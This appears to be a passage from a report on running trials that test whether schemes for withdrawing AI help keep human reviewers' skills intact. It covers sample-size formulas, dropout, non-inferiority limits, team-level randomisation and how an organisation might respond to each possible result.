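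For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*².

A difference of 0.3 therefore takes about 175 people per group. With groups of 12, as in the CPR study, the difference would have to be roughly 1.2, which is far larger than most training methods produce. (The formula gives 1.14, but it is slightly too optimistic for small groups.)

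Small trials also overestimate effects. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, found a difference of 1.7. They sensibly planned their main study to detect a difference half that size, with 26 people per group, and found 0.74.

A trial has to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. If 80% return for the last test, it needs 219 per group to keep 175, or 876 for the design and its three comparison groups. Trattner describes a study in which 474 of 552 people came back after about eight days, but fewer may return after six months. Adjusting for scores on the first test can offset some of the increase. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with the final ones, the adjustment cuts the number needed by about half.

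To show that a design preserves skill, researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then show that the plausible range of results stays within that limit. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a very small trial will nearly always produce one. If two groups are truly equal, showing that they differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations takes about 190 people in each.

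Most employers have fewer reviewers than that, but they could pool results with other firms or follow Gan and Gan's suggestion of giving a new tool to teams in random order and comparing them with teams still waiting. But members of a team tend to resemble each other, so 175 people in a handful of teams provide much less information than 175 separate volunteers.

### What to do with the results

The organisation should decide how it would respond to each possible result before it sees any. If skill declines under the scheme but not among people who do everything by hand, the obvious response is more practice. But if people who got the same amount of manual work at random times did better than those under the scheme, the organisation should change the timing first.

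Reviewers may get worse at catching unfamiliar errors while remaining just as good at catching familiar ones. More of the same cases would not fix that, so the scheme should give them back a different skill to practise, such as diagnosis. Learners who manage at the second-to-last stage but fail once the last help is removed probably need a slower withdrawal, perhaps with a stage in between.

There are two good reasons to abandon a scheme. One is that people with constant help keep their skill just as well, with any difference inside the limit set beforehand, so the extra manual work gains nothing. The other is that even people who do everything by hand fall short of the level the job requires. More practice of the same kind is then unlikely to make them a safe backup, so the organisation needs a second checker or a plan to stop the service when the first checker fails.
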